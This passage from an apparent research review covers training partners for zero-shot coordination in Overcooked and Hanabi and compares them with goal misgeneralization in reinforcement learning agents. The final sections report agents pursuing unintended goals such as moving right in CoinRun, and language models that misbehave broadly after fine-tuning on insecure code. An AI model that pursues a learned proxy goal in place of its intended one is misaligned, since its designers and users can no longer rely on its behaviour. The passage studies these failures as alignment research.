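Many of these results depend on which strangers the researchers chose. Cross-play between runs of one method is a weak test because the agents share a design and a way of learning, so Hui and colleagues also paired their two-player Hanabi agents with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods.

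| Method | With other runs of the same method | With 40 self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Trajectory diversity | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Maximum entropy | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning falls from first place to last. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks real zero-shot ability, but this is too strong, because Cui and colleagues found that off-belief agents scored 16.00 with Clone Bot, the network that imitates human players. Off-belief agents take hints literally, which apparently works much better with partners that play like humans than with self-play agents, which use private codes.

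Testing with the 40 agents also gives an advantage to methods that train with a population. ScaPT's training partners learn to play well with themselves or with the cooperator, using much the same kind of algorithm as the test agents. Similarly, Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with agents that received bonuses for particular jobs, and part of its training data came from other agents of the same type. In both cases, the test partners are new agents of a kind the method encountered in training. These tests fairly measure whether an agent can use what it learned about that kind of partner, but they overestimate how well it would do with a quite different one.

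Models that imitate human players are easier to test with than people, but they tend to be crude. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used half the data to build a training partner and half to build a test partner. Zhang and colleagues' test model learned from three to five games per kitchen and has no memory. A network without memory reproduces a kind of average player. It can't keep to one person's style throughout a game or learn from its partner's behaviour (own argument). An agent might therefore play well with this average player but badly with many of the people it was modelled on.

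Some kitchens also require too little coordination to test the benefit of diverse training partners. Gessler and colleagues' scores show that self-play agents already do well with strangers in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, so training with a population of partners can't improve much on them there. Averaging over the five original kitchens hides this. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their human study by using Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where self-play agents do much worse with strangers. Gessler and colleagues' solution, OvercookedV2, restricts what each cook can see and gives the cooks different information about the task.

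Games with real people remain the best check on whether training partners are realistic, because people make mistakes, have habits and adapt. The human studies of fictitious co-play, TALENTS and the combined method all support varied training. But in the studies of TALENTS and the combined method, each person played only one short game with each agent, which left the two little time to adjust to each other. Nearly all of the self-play partners in these populations also learned from a reward for making soup efficiently, whereas a person may do the dishes just because they prefer that task.

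## Training partners with randomized preferences in Overcooked

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, onion soup and tomato soup each earn 20 points, and tomato soup cooks twice as fast, but the tomatoes are so far away that making onion soup earns more points overall. All of Yu and colleagues' self-play partners therefore cooked onions, so the cooperator trained with them spoiled the soup of people who preferred tomatoes.

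Partners can differ in their conventions or in their preferences. A cook who walks clockwise around the kitchen and one who walks anticlockwise follow different conventions, but both want to serve as much soup as possible, and training with new random seeds can produce either. A cook who prefers tomatoes is willing to give up points for them. Training on the game's reward discourages that choice, so it rarely produces such a partner. Hidden-utility self-play, which Yu and colleagues propose, produces these partners by training them on a different reward.

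### A game with a hidden reward

The method uses a game in which the two players want different things. The first player, with policy $\pi_a$, maximizes the task reward $R_t$. Its partner, with policy $\pi_w$, maximizes a hidden reward $R_w$ that only the partner can see. The two policies are in equilibrium if

$$J(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R_t)\ge J(\pi_a',\pi_w\mid R_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R_w)\ge J(\pi_a,\pi_w'\mid R_w)$$

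for all alternative policies $\pi_a'$ and $\pi_w'$.

Hidden-utility self-play builds on reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG) and, like RPG, defines the altered reward as a weighted sum of game events, $R_w=w\cdot\phi$. RPG alters the reward for both players and keeps the pair that scores best in the original game, whereas hidden-utility self-play alters only the partner's reward and keeps partners because they behave differently, even if they score badly.

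For the three kitchens that only have onions, Yu and colleagues draw each weight from a short list.

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Serving a soup | −10, 0 |
| Points the team earns for orders | 0, 1 |

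This allows 216 different partners (own calculation). Suppose one has a weight of 1 for the team's points, −10 for serving and 0 for everything else. It earns a reward of 20 when the other cook serves a soup, but only 10 when it serves the soup itself. It therefore still gains from serving, but gains more by leaving that to the other cook.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 36 weight vectors and train a pair of agents with each.
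2. Count how often each event happens in each pair's games, and keep the 18 partners that differ most.
3. Add 18 partners trained on the game's reward, made up of three checkpoints from each of six policies in a maximum-entropy population.
4. Train a cooperator with a memory on the game's reward, drawing its partners at random from this pool of 36.

The second step is necessary because many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour. The program starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases

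$$\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\,\bigl|n_k^{(i)}-n_k^{(j)}\bigr|.$$

Here $S$ is the set of partners kept so far, $n_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times event $k$ happens in pair $i$'s games, and $c_k$ scales the counts so that common events don't dominate. In RPG, a person had to filter out the duplicates.

Two cooks who walk round a ring in opposite directions follow different conventions but have almost the same event counts, so the program may discard one of them as a duplicate (own argument). The random weights therefore mainly add different preferences, and most of the different conventions have to come from the partners trained on the game's reward.

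### Why a suitable reward always exists

Yu and colleagues support the method with two theoretical results. According to Lemma 5.1, for any policy $\pi$ that depends only on the current situation, there is a hidden reward under which $\pi$ is the partner's policy in some equilibrium. The lemma therefore doesn't cover people who adapt to the other player during a game.

Theorem 5.1 extends this to a population of people. For any $\epsilon>0$, there is a distribution of hidden rewards, with one equilibrium chosen for each, such that any cooperator that does as well as possible with the resulting partners comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable average score with the real people.

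As stated, however, the lemma is trivially true (own argument). If the hidden reward is zero everywhere, the partner earns zero whatever it does, so every policy is a best response. Any policy $\pi$ therefore forms an equilibrium with the first player's best response to it. The theorem is not much harder to satisfy, because a constant reward of 1, 2 or 3 also leaves the partner indifferent, and each constant could serve as a label for one human policy. Training on such a reward would be useless because it gives the partner no reason to learn one policy rather than another.

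The proof in the paper's appendix covers a more demanding case, in which players also receive a bonus for randomness, equal to $\alpha$ times the entropy of their choices. A reward of zero no longer works, since the partner would choose its actions completely at random. But there is still an easy solution if $\pi$ gives every action some probability (own argument). Let the hidden reward be $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. If the partner chooses actions with probabilities $d(a)$ in situation *s*, its reward and bonus add up to

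$$\alpha\sum_a d(a)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{d(a)},$$

which is zero if $d$ matches $\pi$ and negative otherwise. The partner therefore learns exactly $\pi$. But this reward needs a number for every action in every situation, so specifying it takes as much information as specifying the policy itself.

Neither version explains why random rewards should produce partners that resemble people. The method is useful because it restricts the rewards to a few event features. Yu and colleagues argue that such features can describe most human preferences in Overcooked, but only experiments can show whether they do.

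### Results with simulated partners

Yu and colleagues compared hidden-utility self-play with fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy population training and trajectory diversity, using a pool of 36 partners for each. Randomized preferences made little difference when the trained cooperators played with models that imitate humans. Hidden-utility self-play scored slightly higher than the alternatives in Asymmetric Advantages and about the same as the best of them in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the human models, which divide the cooking and serving in fewer ways than the people they imitate.

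The benefit was clearer with scripted partners that have strong preferences. A "placement" script keeps putting one ingredient in the pot, while an "everywhere" script keeps putting items on the counters. The last column shows the scores of hidden-utility self-play.

| Kitchen | Scripted partner | Other three methods | Hidden utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement | 323.6–334.8 | 376.8 |
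| Asymmetric Advantages | Onion placement and serving | 290.0–298.5 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Onions everywhere | 109.1–124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Dishes everywhere | 94.4–107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions everywhere | 63.7–88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Dishes everywhere | 53.0–57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement | 15.6–23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomato placement and serving | 164.8–180.4 | 234.6 |
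| Many Orders | Tomato placement | 225.8–282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Tomato placement and serving | 295.7–329.1 | 324.5 |

With the partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, the cooperator trained with hidden-utility self-play served about 14 soups per game, while the other cooperators served about one. The random weights probably don't explain the whole gap. In Distant Tomato, the researchers also gave the cooperators extra training rewards for handling tomatoes well, including 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes. These rewards shrank during training but never fell below half their original size. They apparently applied to all four methods, but a cooperator whose partners cook only onions would rarely see a pot of tomatoes and so would rarely earn these rewards (own argument).

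The scripted partners were also a favourable test, because they had preferences that the designers had already thought of. Putting tomatoes in the pot, for example, is one of the events that the random weights can reward. Yu and colleagues did check that the scripted partners' event counts differed from those of the training partners.

### Results with people

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 people and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The participants first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games, trying to score as high as possible. People in earlier tests had found the agents uncomfortably fast, so the researchers inserted seven idle steps before each of an agent's moves.

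In the free-play stage, participants clearly preferred hidden-utility self-play in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked the maximum-entropy agent higher. The next table shows the average second-stage scores across both starting positions.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
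| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The gain in Many Orders came from a pot in the middle of the kitchen that the other agents mostly ignored. The hidden-utility agent took 5.64 soups per game from it, and the others took between 1.33 and 2.03. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent was better at passing onions over the counter.

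The method had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated it. The differences there are small compared with the spread between games, so they may be due to chance, but they show no sign of an improvement. A likely reason is that people who want a high score can cook onions, and every agent can help with that. Yu and colleagues recognise that people may adapt to the agent.

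The agent's behaviour changed as intended. It correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game to pots that already contained tomatoes, while the other agents never did. It also ruined fewer tomato soups. Randomized preferences made the agent more accommodating but did not help people who were playing for points.

### Do duplicates hurt?

Yu and colleagues tested the filtering step by keeping all 36 partners with random preferences, along with the 18 trained on the game's reward. Scores with the human models fell from about 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from about 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit, but hardly changed in Asymmetric Advantages. The researchers conclude that duplicate partners can make the cooperator worse at generalizing.

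Duplicates alone can't explain the drop. In another test, they trained a cooperator with the same kind of unfiltered pool but left out the 18 partners trained on the game's reward. It scored about 158 in Coordination Ring and 97 in Counter Circuit, better than the cooperator trained with the larger pool, though both pools contained all the duplicates. The larger pool may have needed more training, although doubling the pool to 72 partners made little difference to the other methods.

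### Generating test partners with ZSC-Eval

Random preferences can also supply strangers for testing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, train each test partner on

$$r_w=r+w\cdot\phi,$$

where *r* is the game's reward and at most three of the weights in *w* differ from zero. Yu and colleagues' partners may have no interest in the team's points at all. These test partners always value them to some extent, which discourages sabotage, and the limit on the weights rules out very odd combinations of preferences. For each partner, Wang and colleagues also train an approximate best response. They discard any partner that can't complete a single delivery even with its best response.

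They then select a varied set from up to 194 candidates. Two partners may act differently but need the same help, so the selection compares their best responses. Let $\theta_i$ be the vector of event counts for the best response to partner *i*, and let $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$. The program looks for the subset of partners for which the determinant of *K* is largest. For two partners, this is

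$$\det K=|\theta_1|^2|\theta_2|^2\sin^2\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is zero if both best responses do the same things in the same proportions. The final test set also includes less skilled checkpoints of the selected partners.

The test divides a cooperator's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. A result of 0.8 means the cooperator earned 80% of what it could have earned with that partner. Without this adjustment, partners who are easy to score with would dominate the average.

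Across nine kitchens and three population sizes, hidden-utility self-play came first in 48% of the comparisons and the maximum-entropy method in 30%. Self-play came last in 81%. But hidden-utility self-play has a built-in advantage because its training partners and the test partners both come from random weights on much the same events. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the two sets as analogous.

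A comparison with human players suggests the test is still useful. Wang and colleagues collected valid results from 145 people and ranked five methods by how well they scored when paired with these players in two kitchens. The table shows how closely the ranking from each kind of simulated test matched the human ranking, with 1 meaning the order was the same.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
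|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The one such swap in ZSC-Eval's results was in Coordination Ring, where hidden-utility self-play ranked second in the test but third with people. A test that favours methods trained with partners like those in the test would tend to produce a swap in this direction, but a single swap is weak evidence.

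Hidden-utility self-play also had no clear lead in a football simulation with three cooperating players. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.81 for trajectory diversity and 0.78 for both fictitious co-play and the maximum-entropy method, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Self-play scored only 0.20.

In Overcooked, all the methods did relatively worse with the more skilled half of the test partners, and larger training populations helped less with these partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training populations contain too few kinds of expert.

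Other researchers have adopted the approach. For example, Yang and colleagues test their cooperators with partners trained on ZSC-Eval's events, and exclude these partners and their weights from training.

### Different shaping rewards for the same task

Partners may also differ because their designers used different rewards to help them learn. If agents earn a reward only when they deliver a soup, they may rarely receive any feedback early in training. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for steps along the way. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, study cooks who have the same delivery reward but different extra rewards:

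$$R=R_{\text{sparse}}+\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k f_k.$$

Three of the features reward putting ingredients in the pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The other three reward standing close to the dishes, a pot or a soup. Each weight lies between 0 and 10. Unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier, these extra rewards can change which policies are best. A cook with a large weight for being near a pot may linger there even when it should be serving (own argument). The weight then acts as a hidden preference, although the designer only meant the reward to speed up learning.

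Powell and colleagues choose ten sets of weights in one of four ways:

- The random method draws every weight independently.
- The stratified method divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and draws once from each part, so the whole range appears.
- The predictor method trains a small neural network on 41 earlier results, then picks the most promising of 1,000 random sets.
- The language-model method gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 results and asks for sets that perform well and lead to different behaviour.

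For each set of weights, the method trains a population with trajectory diversity and a best response to that population. The final agent chooses each action by a vote among the ten best responses. Its test partners are ordinary agents trained with random shaping weights that weren't used in its training.

The table shows the average delivery reward in three kitchens, using the researchers' names for the layouts. Cooks can share the whole kitchen in Random3, while the other two layouts encourage or force them to work together from separate areas.

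| Method | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory diversity, single agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten agents voting, same shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Voting, random shaping | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Voting, language model's choice | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Voting, predictor's choice | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Voting, stratified choice | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

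The predictor and stratified methods scored 62% to 119% higher than voting with a single reward shaping. Even without varied rewards, voting more than tripled the score in Random3. Powell and colleagues describe the gain from voting as generally 40–70%, but those figures seem to measure how far the single agent's score falls below the voting agent's. The gains over the single agent were 59% to 227% (own calculation).

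The poor result for hidden-utility self-play is harder to interpret. The method scored about the same as a single trajectory-diversity agent, so it gained little from randomized preferences here. But it was tested as a single agent and compared with votes among ten agents, each with its own training population. Powell and colleagues did not test a vote among several hidden-utility agents.

More varied weights didn't always lead to better cooperation. The predictor's choices covered 63% of the possible range, compared with 92% for the random method, but scored higher than the random choices in all three kitchens. The stratified method covered 97% and also did well. If the researchers drew only one group of ten sets per method, as seems likely, some of the differences between methods may be due to chance in the draw.

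### Hand-made features, cost and unintended behaviour

All these methods need someone to list the events that partners might care about. For the Distant Tomato kitchen, Yu and colleagues' list includes "catastrophic placement", adding an ingredient that makes a soup worthless. Designers who can define this event already understand how cooperation in that kitchen goes wrong. Yu and colleagues also allow weights of 0, 10 and 20 for fetching tomatoes but only −5, 0 and 5 for fetching onions, so the random partners tend to prefer tomatoes from the start. Both Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues call the hand-made events a major limitation.

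Training many partners also takes a lot of computation. Hidden-utility self-play needs 36 training runs for its random preferences and at least six for the partners trained on the game's reward, while the methods it was compared with needed 12. The cooperator also had to play 300 games in parallel to learn reliably. With 50 or 100, training became unstable and broke down in three of the five kitchens. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the partners, which makes the policy gradient noisier.

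Training one network that receives the preference weights as an input takes less computation. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) do this in *Controllable Complementarity*, training an agent by self-play and drawing new weights for serving, plating and putting onions in the pot at the start of each game. Tang and colleagues' single network in Agar.io largely ignored its weights, but McDonald and Gonzalez always kept the team's reward and varied the weights of only three simple events. They report that, with all the weights set to zero, the agent was a better partner than an ordinary self-play agent in a study with 59 people. In a second study, people found the agent more effective and enjoyable when they could set the weights themselves. The method still requires someone to choose the events by hand.

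Finally, an agent trained on a reward may not behave as the designer intended, as Teiletche and colleagues found when they compared programs with rewards. A partner that gets 10 points for taking an onion and nothing for cooking might cover the counters with onions (own example). Teiletche and colleagues point out that the problem is worse with several agents, because what one agent does depends on the others. A partner rewarded for serving soup may never get the chance if the agent it trains with always reaches the pot first. Its event counts would then not show this preference, and the filter might discard it as a duplicate (own argument).

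## Are distinct equilibria a useful analogue of distinct learned goals?

Some of Yu and colleagues' cooks prefer tomatoes because the researchers rewarded that preference. An agent can also learn to pursue something that nobody meant to reward. Its learned goal, which is what it reliably pursues in new situations, then differs from its training reward. Could methods that find several equilibria in one game also find the several goals that one training reward allows?

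### Goal misgeneralization

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills, but they behaved as if their goal were to move right.

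Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. The training reward was not wrong, but reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event in the training levels, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued.

The score alone can hide the problem, because it can look like partial success. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent picked up the coin in 59.1% of the levels with randomly placed coins. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right picked it up in 55.5%.

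### From equilibria to goals

The closest published comparison is *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020). Ordinary training follows the steepest path to a better score, which tends to lead to the same easy solutions. Ridge Rider starts where the score is almost flat and explores several separate directions in which it curves towards improvement (eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). In a game with seven levers worth 1, two worth 0.8 and one worth 0.6, it found all three types of solution, including the 0.6 lever, which is the best choice with a stranger.

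Parker-Holder and colleagues then adapted the method to a task with coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, colour predicts the correct label better than shape does, but in the test images colour usually predicts the wrong label. An ordinary network scored 87% in training and 18% in the test. The adapted method scored 66% and 58%, which suggests that it relied more on shape. They see a "conceptual connection" between this problem and their earlier one, but the digit task is about which features a classifier uses, not about goals.

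Extending the comparison to goals gives an argument with four premises (own argument):

1. Several solutions satisfy the same training reward.
2. Accidents of training choose among them.
3. The choice shows only outside training, with a new partner or in a new environment.
4. Changing the reward or searching for variety uncovers the alternatives.

If all four hold for goals as they do for equilibria, methods for finding equilibria can help a designer list the goals a system might learn.

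### Equal and unequal solutions

The first premise holds in CoinRun, where an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that moves right earn the same training reward. The stag hunt is a poor model of CoinRun because stag hunters and hare hunters already earn different rewards in training. Hanabi's conventions are a much closer match because they also earn equal scores.

A lone agent can't be in anything like the hare equilibrium (own argument). In a one-player game, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, so all the equilibria have the same score. A lone agent with a lower score may be stuck, but no partner's behaviour makes its policy the best one available.

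The best reply is that real training only gets close to the highest score. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a proxy goal that leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but conflicts with it in a fraction $\alpha$ of them. They scale the score to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that training gets within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha\le\epsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level meets this standard, because it loses at most 1 in each level where the goals conflict and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. For example, if the goals conflict in 1% of levels and training only gets within 0.02 of the best average, it can still produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal.

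So the solutions don't need to have exactly equal scores. But the theorem only shows that the proxy can survive, not that it is likely to. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. A gap as large as the one between stag and hare would exceed any reasonable margin.

### What chooses among the solutions

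The clearest evidence that chance can determine which goal an agent learns comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze and changed only the random seed, which set the initial network and the training mazes. When each agent could then choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line and others for the gem.

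The reason seems to be that an image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents which learned to spot the yellow line through the green channel later preferred the green line, while those that used the red channel preferred the gem. When they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the preferences split about evenly, though many agents had no strong preference.

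Chance mattered much less in other tests. On textured backgrounds, most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. Langosco and colleagues found the same preference in 89% of trials in a similar maze, and reported that behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across seeds.

Games show the same mixture of chance and bias. A pair of Hanabi agents learns one of 120 equivalent colour codes by chance, but 98.6% of random starts in the example stag hunt lead the players to hunt hare. The second premise should therefore be that something other than the reward determines which solution is learned, sometimes chance and sometimes a strong bias of the learning method towards one solution.

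This change to the premise makes the search methods more useful, because retraining with new seeds is an inefficient way to find alternatives when there is a strong bias. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, training 100 agents gives an 18% chance of seeing one, and a 95% chance requires about 1,530 runs (own calculation).

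#### Training history

The order of training can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Most agents then trained on a second goal object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

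The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and the scores predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object has a list of features $\phi$, and its value to the agent is $\phi\cdot Sw$. Here $w$ holds the agent's learned values, and the matrix $S$ describes how easily it learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Long enough training on a goal with features $\phi$ changes the values to approximately

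$$w'=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\|S^{T}\phi\|^2}\,S^{T}\phi,$$

so learning stops once the goal object's value reaches $1/\tau$.

Suppose the agent learns all features equally well and never confuses them, and the target value is 2. The table shows what happens if it first trains on a red cross and then on a red ring (own calculation).

| | Value of "cross" | Value of "ring" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
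| After the red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the red ring | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The red ring now has its full value of 2, but the red cross has risen to 2.5. In the model, an agent that meets both will choose the cross 62% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring. The second stage didn't correct this because the agent never had to choose between the two. Reversing the order of training reverses the preference.

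Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so we can't tell from their results how much of the variation comes from chance. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the preferences nearly as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences.

#### Language models

Recent work on language models has mostly studied behaviour rather than goals. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning schedules made little difference to the outcome. Small details of the data can matter more. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the examples but not their content greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers. *An Emergent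 Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the apparent recovery depended largely on response length.

The effect of the seed may also depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models trained from different seeds predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions did not. This suggests that seeds may matter less in large models than in small maze agents. But two models can predict nearly the same text and still act differently in a rare situation, and none of these studies tests for that by varying the seed and measuring the learned goal.

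### When the choice becomes visible

A new environment reveals a goal only if the candidate goals lead to different actions there. Moving the coin showed that Langosco and colleagues' agents were not seeking it. But the agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of moving right for its own sake, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

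The critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two parts of the learner had therefore generalized differently, and neither had learned to value the coin. Saying that a training run produces one goal is a simplification, like describing a pair of Hanabi players by only one player's convention.

The same limit applies to cross-play. Two Hanabi agents may agree about every hint that comes up in a test but disagree about a rare one. To tell two candidates apart, a designer has to find a situation where they conflict, and can then add it to training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went for the coin wherever it was in later tests. What counts as "outside training" therefore depends on which situations the designer has looked at so far.

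### Listing the alternatives

A designer could apply reward randomization to CoinRun almost unchanged (own suggestion). They would train separate agents to collect coins, move right, touch walls and so on, then train each one further with the coin at the end of the level. Any agent that earns the full reward and keeps its old behaviour in new levels has a goal compatible with the training reward. Brown and Young's results suggest that many of these first goals would persist through the second stage.

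But starting agents with other rewards would only show which goals are possible, not how likely ordinary training is to produce them. Tang and colleagues didn't need to know how often ordinary training finds the stag equilibrium, because they wanted a good solution however unlikely it was. A designer who fears a bad goal does need to know whether ordinary training is likely to produce it.

Armstrong and colleagues instead searched for a variety of rewards. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the training data with images from 50 levels where the coin was in random places, without reward information for those levels. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person chose the coin reward, an agent trained on it reached the coin in 71.7% of new levels. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of both candidates reached it in 65.4%.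 This comes closest to demonstrating the fourth premise for goals, but it covers one game and two candidates, and the algorithm is proprietary.

#### Features that nobody listed

The designers of Monster-Hunt knew which three events mattered, but a learned goal may depend on something no designer would think to list. Few people would have listed "bright in the green channel" as a possible goal of a maze agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek arrived at it only after seeing agents behave unexpectedly.

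Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method answers part of this objection, because it needs no list of proxy goals. It measures an agent's regret in a level $\theta$, which is how far its score falls below the best possible score there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If a mouse goes to the top-left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, its average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best for any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current regret-based methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization than training on random levels, though some still failed at times.

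However, the adversary can only choose from levels the designer has made possible. If every goal object in those levels is yellow, no level will expose a preference for the green channel (own argument). ACE also needed images in which the coin had moved. These methods replace a list of goals with a range of situations. The range is probably easier to make broad enough, but the designer can still leave out a situation that matters. The designer must also be able to reward the right behaviour in those situations.

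### What holds a solution in place

Stag hunters and hare hunters want the same payoff but have reason to expect different behavior from their partners. An agent that moves right in CoinRun has no partner, so its difference from a coin-seeking agent seems deeper than a difference in expectations.

For a simple agent, though, the word "expectation" may describe the training rather than the agent (own argument). In the single-move stag hunt, a policy is one probability, with no separate estimate of what the partner will do. The partner's behaviour affected the gradient during training, as the coin's fixed position did for the CoinRun agent. Each agent's partner is part of its environment. In either case, a designer can train the agent to do something else by changing the environment and keeping the reward the same.

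The two solutions still differ in how stable they are. A player who starts hunting the stag alone loses points, so training pushes it back towards the hare. A CoinRun agent that starts to seek the coin loses nothing in the training levels, because seeking the coin and moving right earn the same reward there. That may be why random coins in 2% of levels had such a large effect. Also, each hare hunter takes the hare partly because the other does, whereas the coin is at the end of the level wherever the agent goes.

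For systems that interact after deployment, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes misalignment from equilibrium selection risk, which it defines as the risk that a deployment moves a group towards an equilibrium with lower social welfare. The stag hunt supports this distinction, because two agents with exactly the goals their designers intended can still both take the hare.

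### One policy, many rewards

Finding a new equilibrium produces a policy, but we can't tell from a policy alone which reward it optimizes. Ng and Russell raised this problem in 2000, in early work on inferring rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). In the extreme case, a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, which makes Yu and colleagues' Lemma 5.1 trivial.

A bonus for random choices rules out that solution but leaves many others. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a known result for an agent with such a bonus. For a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, each of the following rewards makes $\pi$ optimal:

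$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s).$$

Here $\nu$ represents how much the agent values being in a situation, and it can be any function of time and situation that is zero at the end. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that behaviour reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, so we can't fully separate the two by observing one agent's policy.

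Some of these differences never affect behaviour. For an agent that chooses better actions more often, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. The other moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the average, which can affect behaviour if the probabilities of those results later change.

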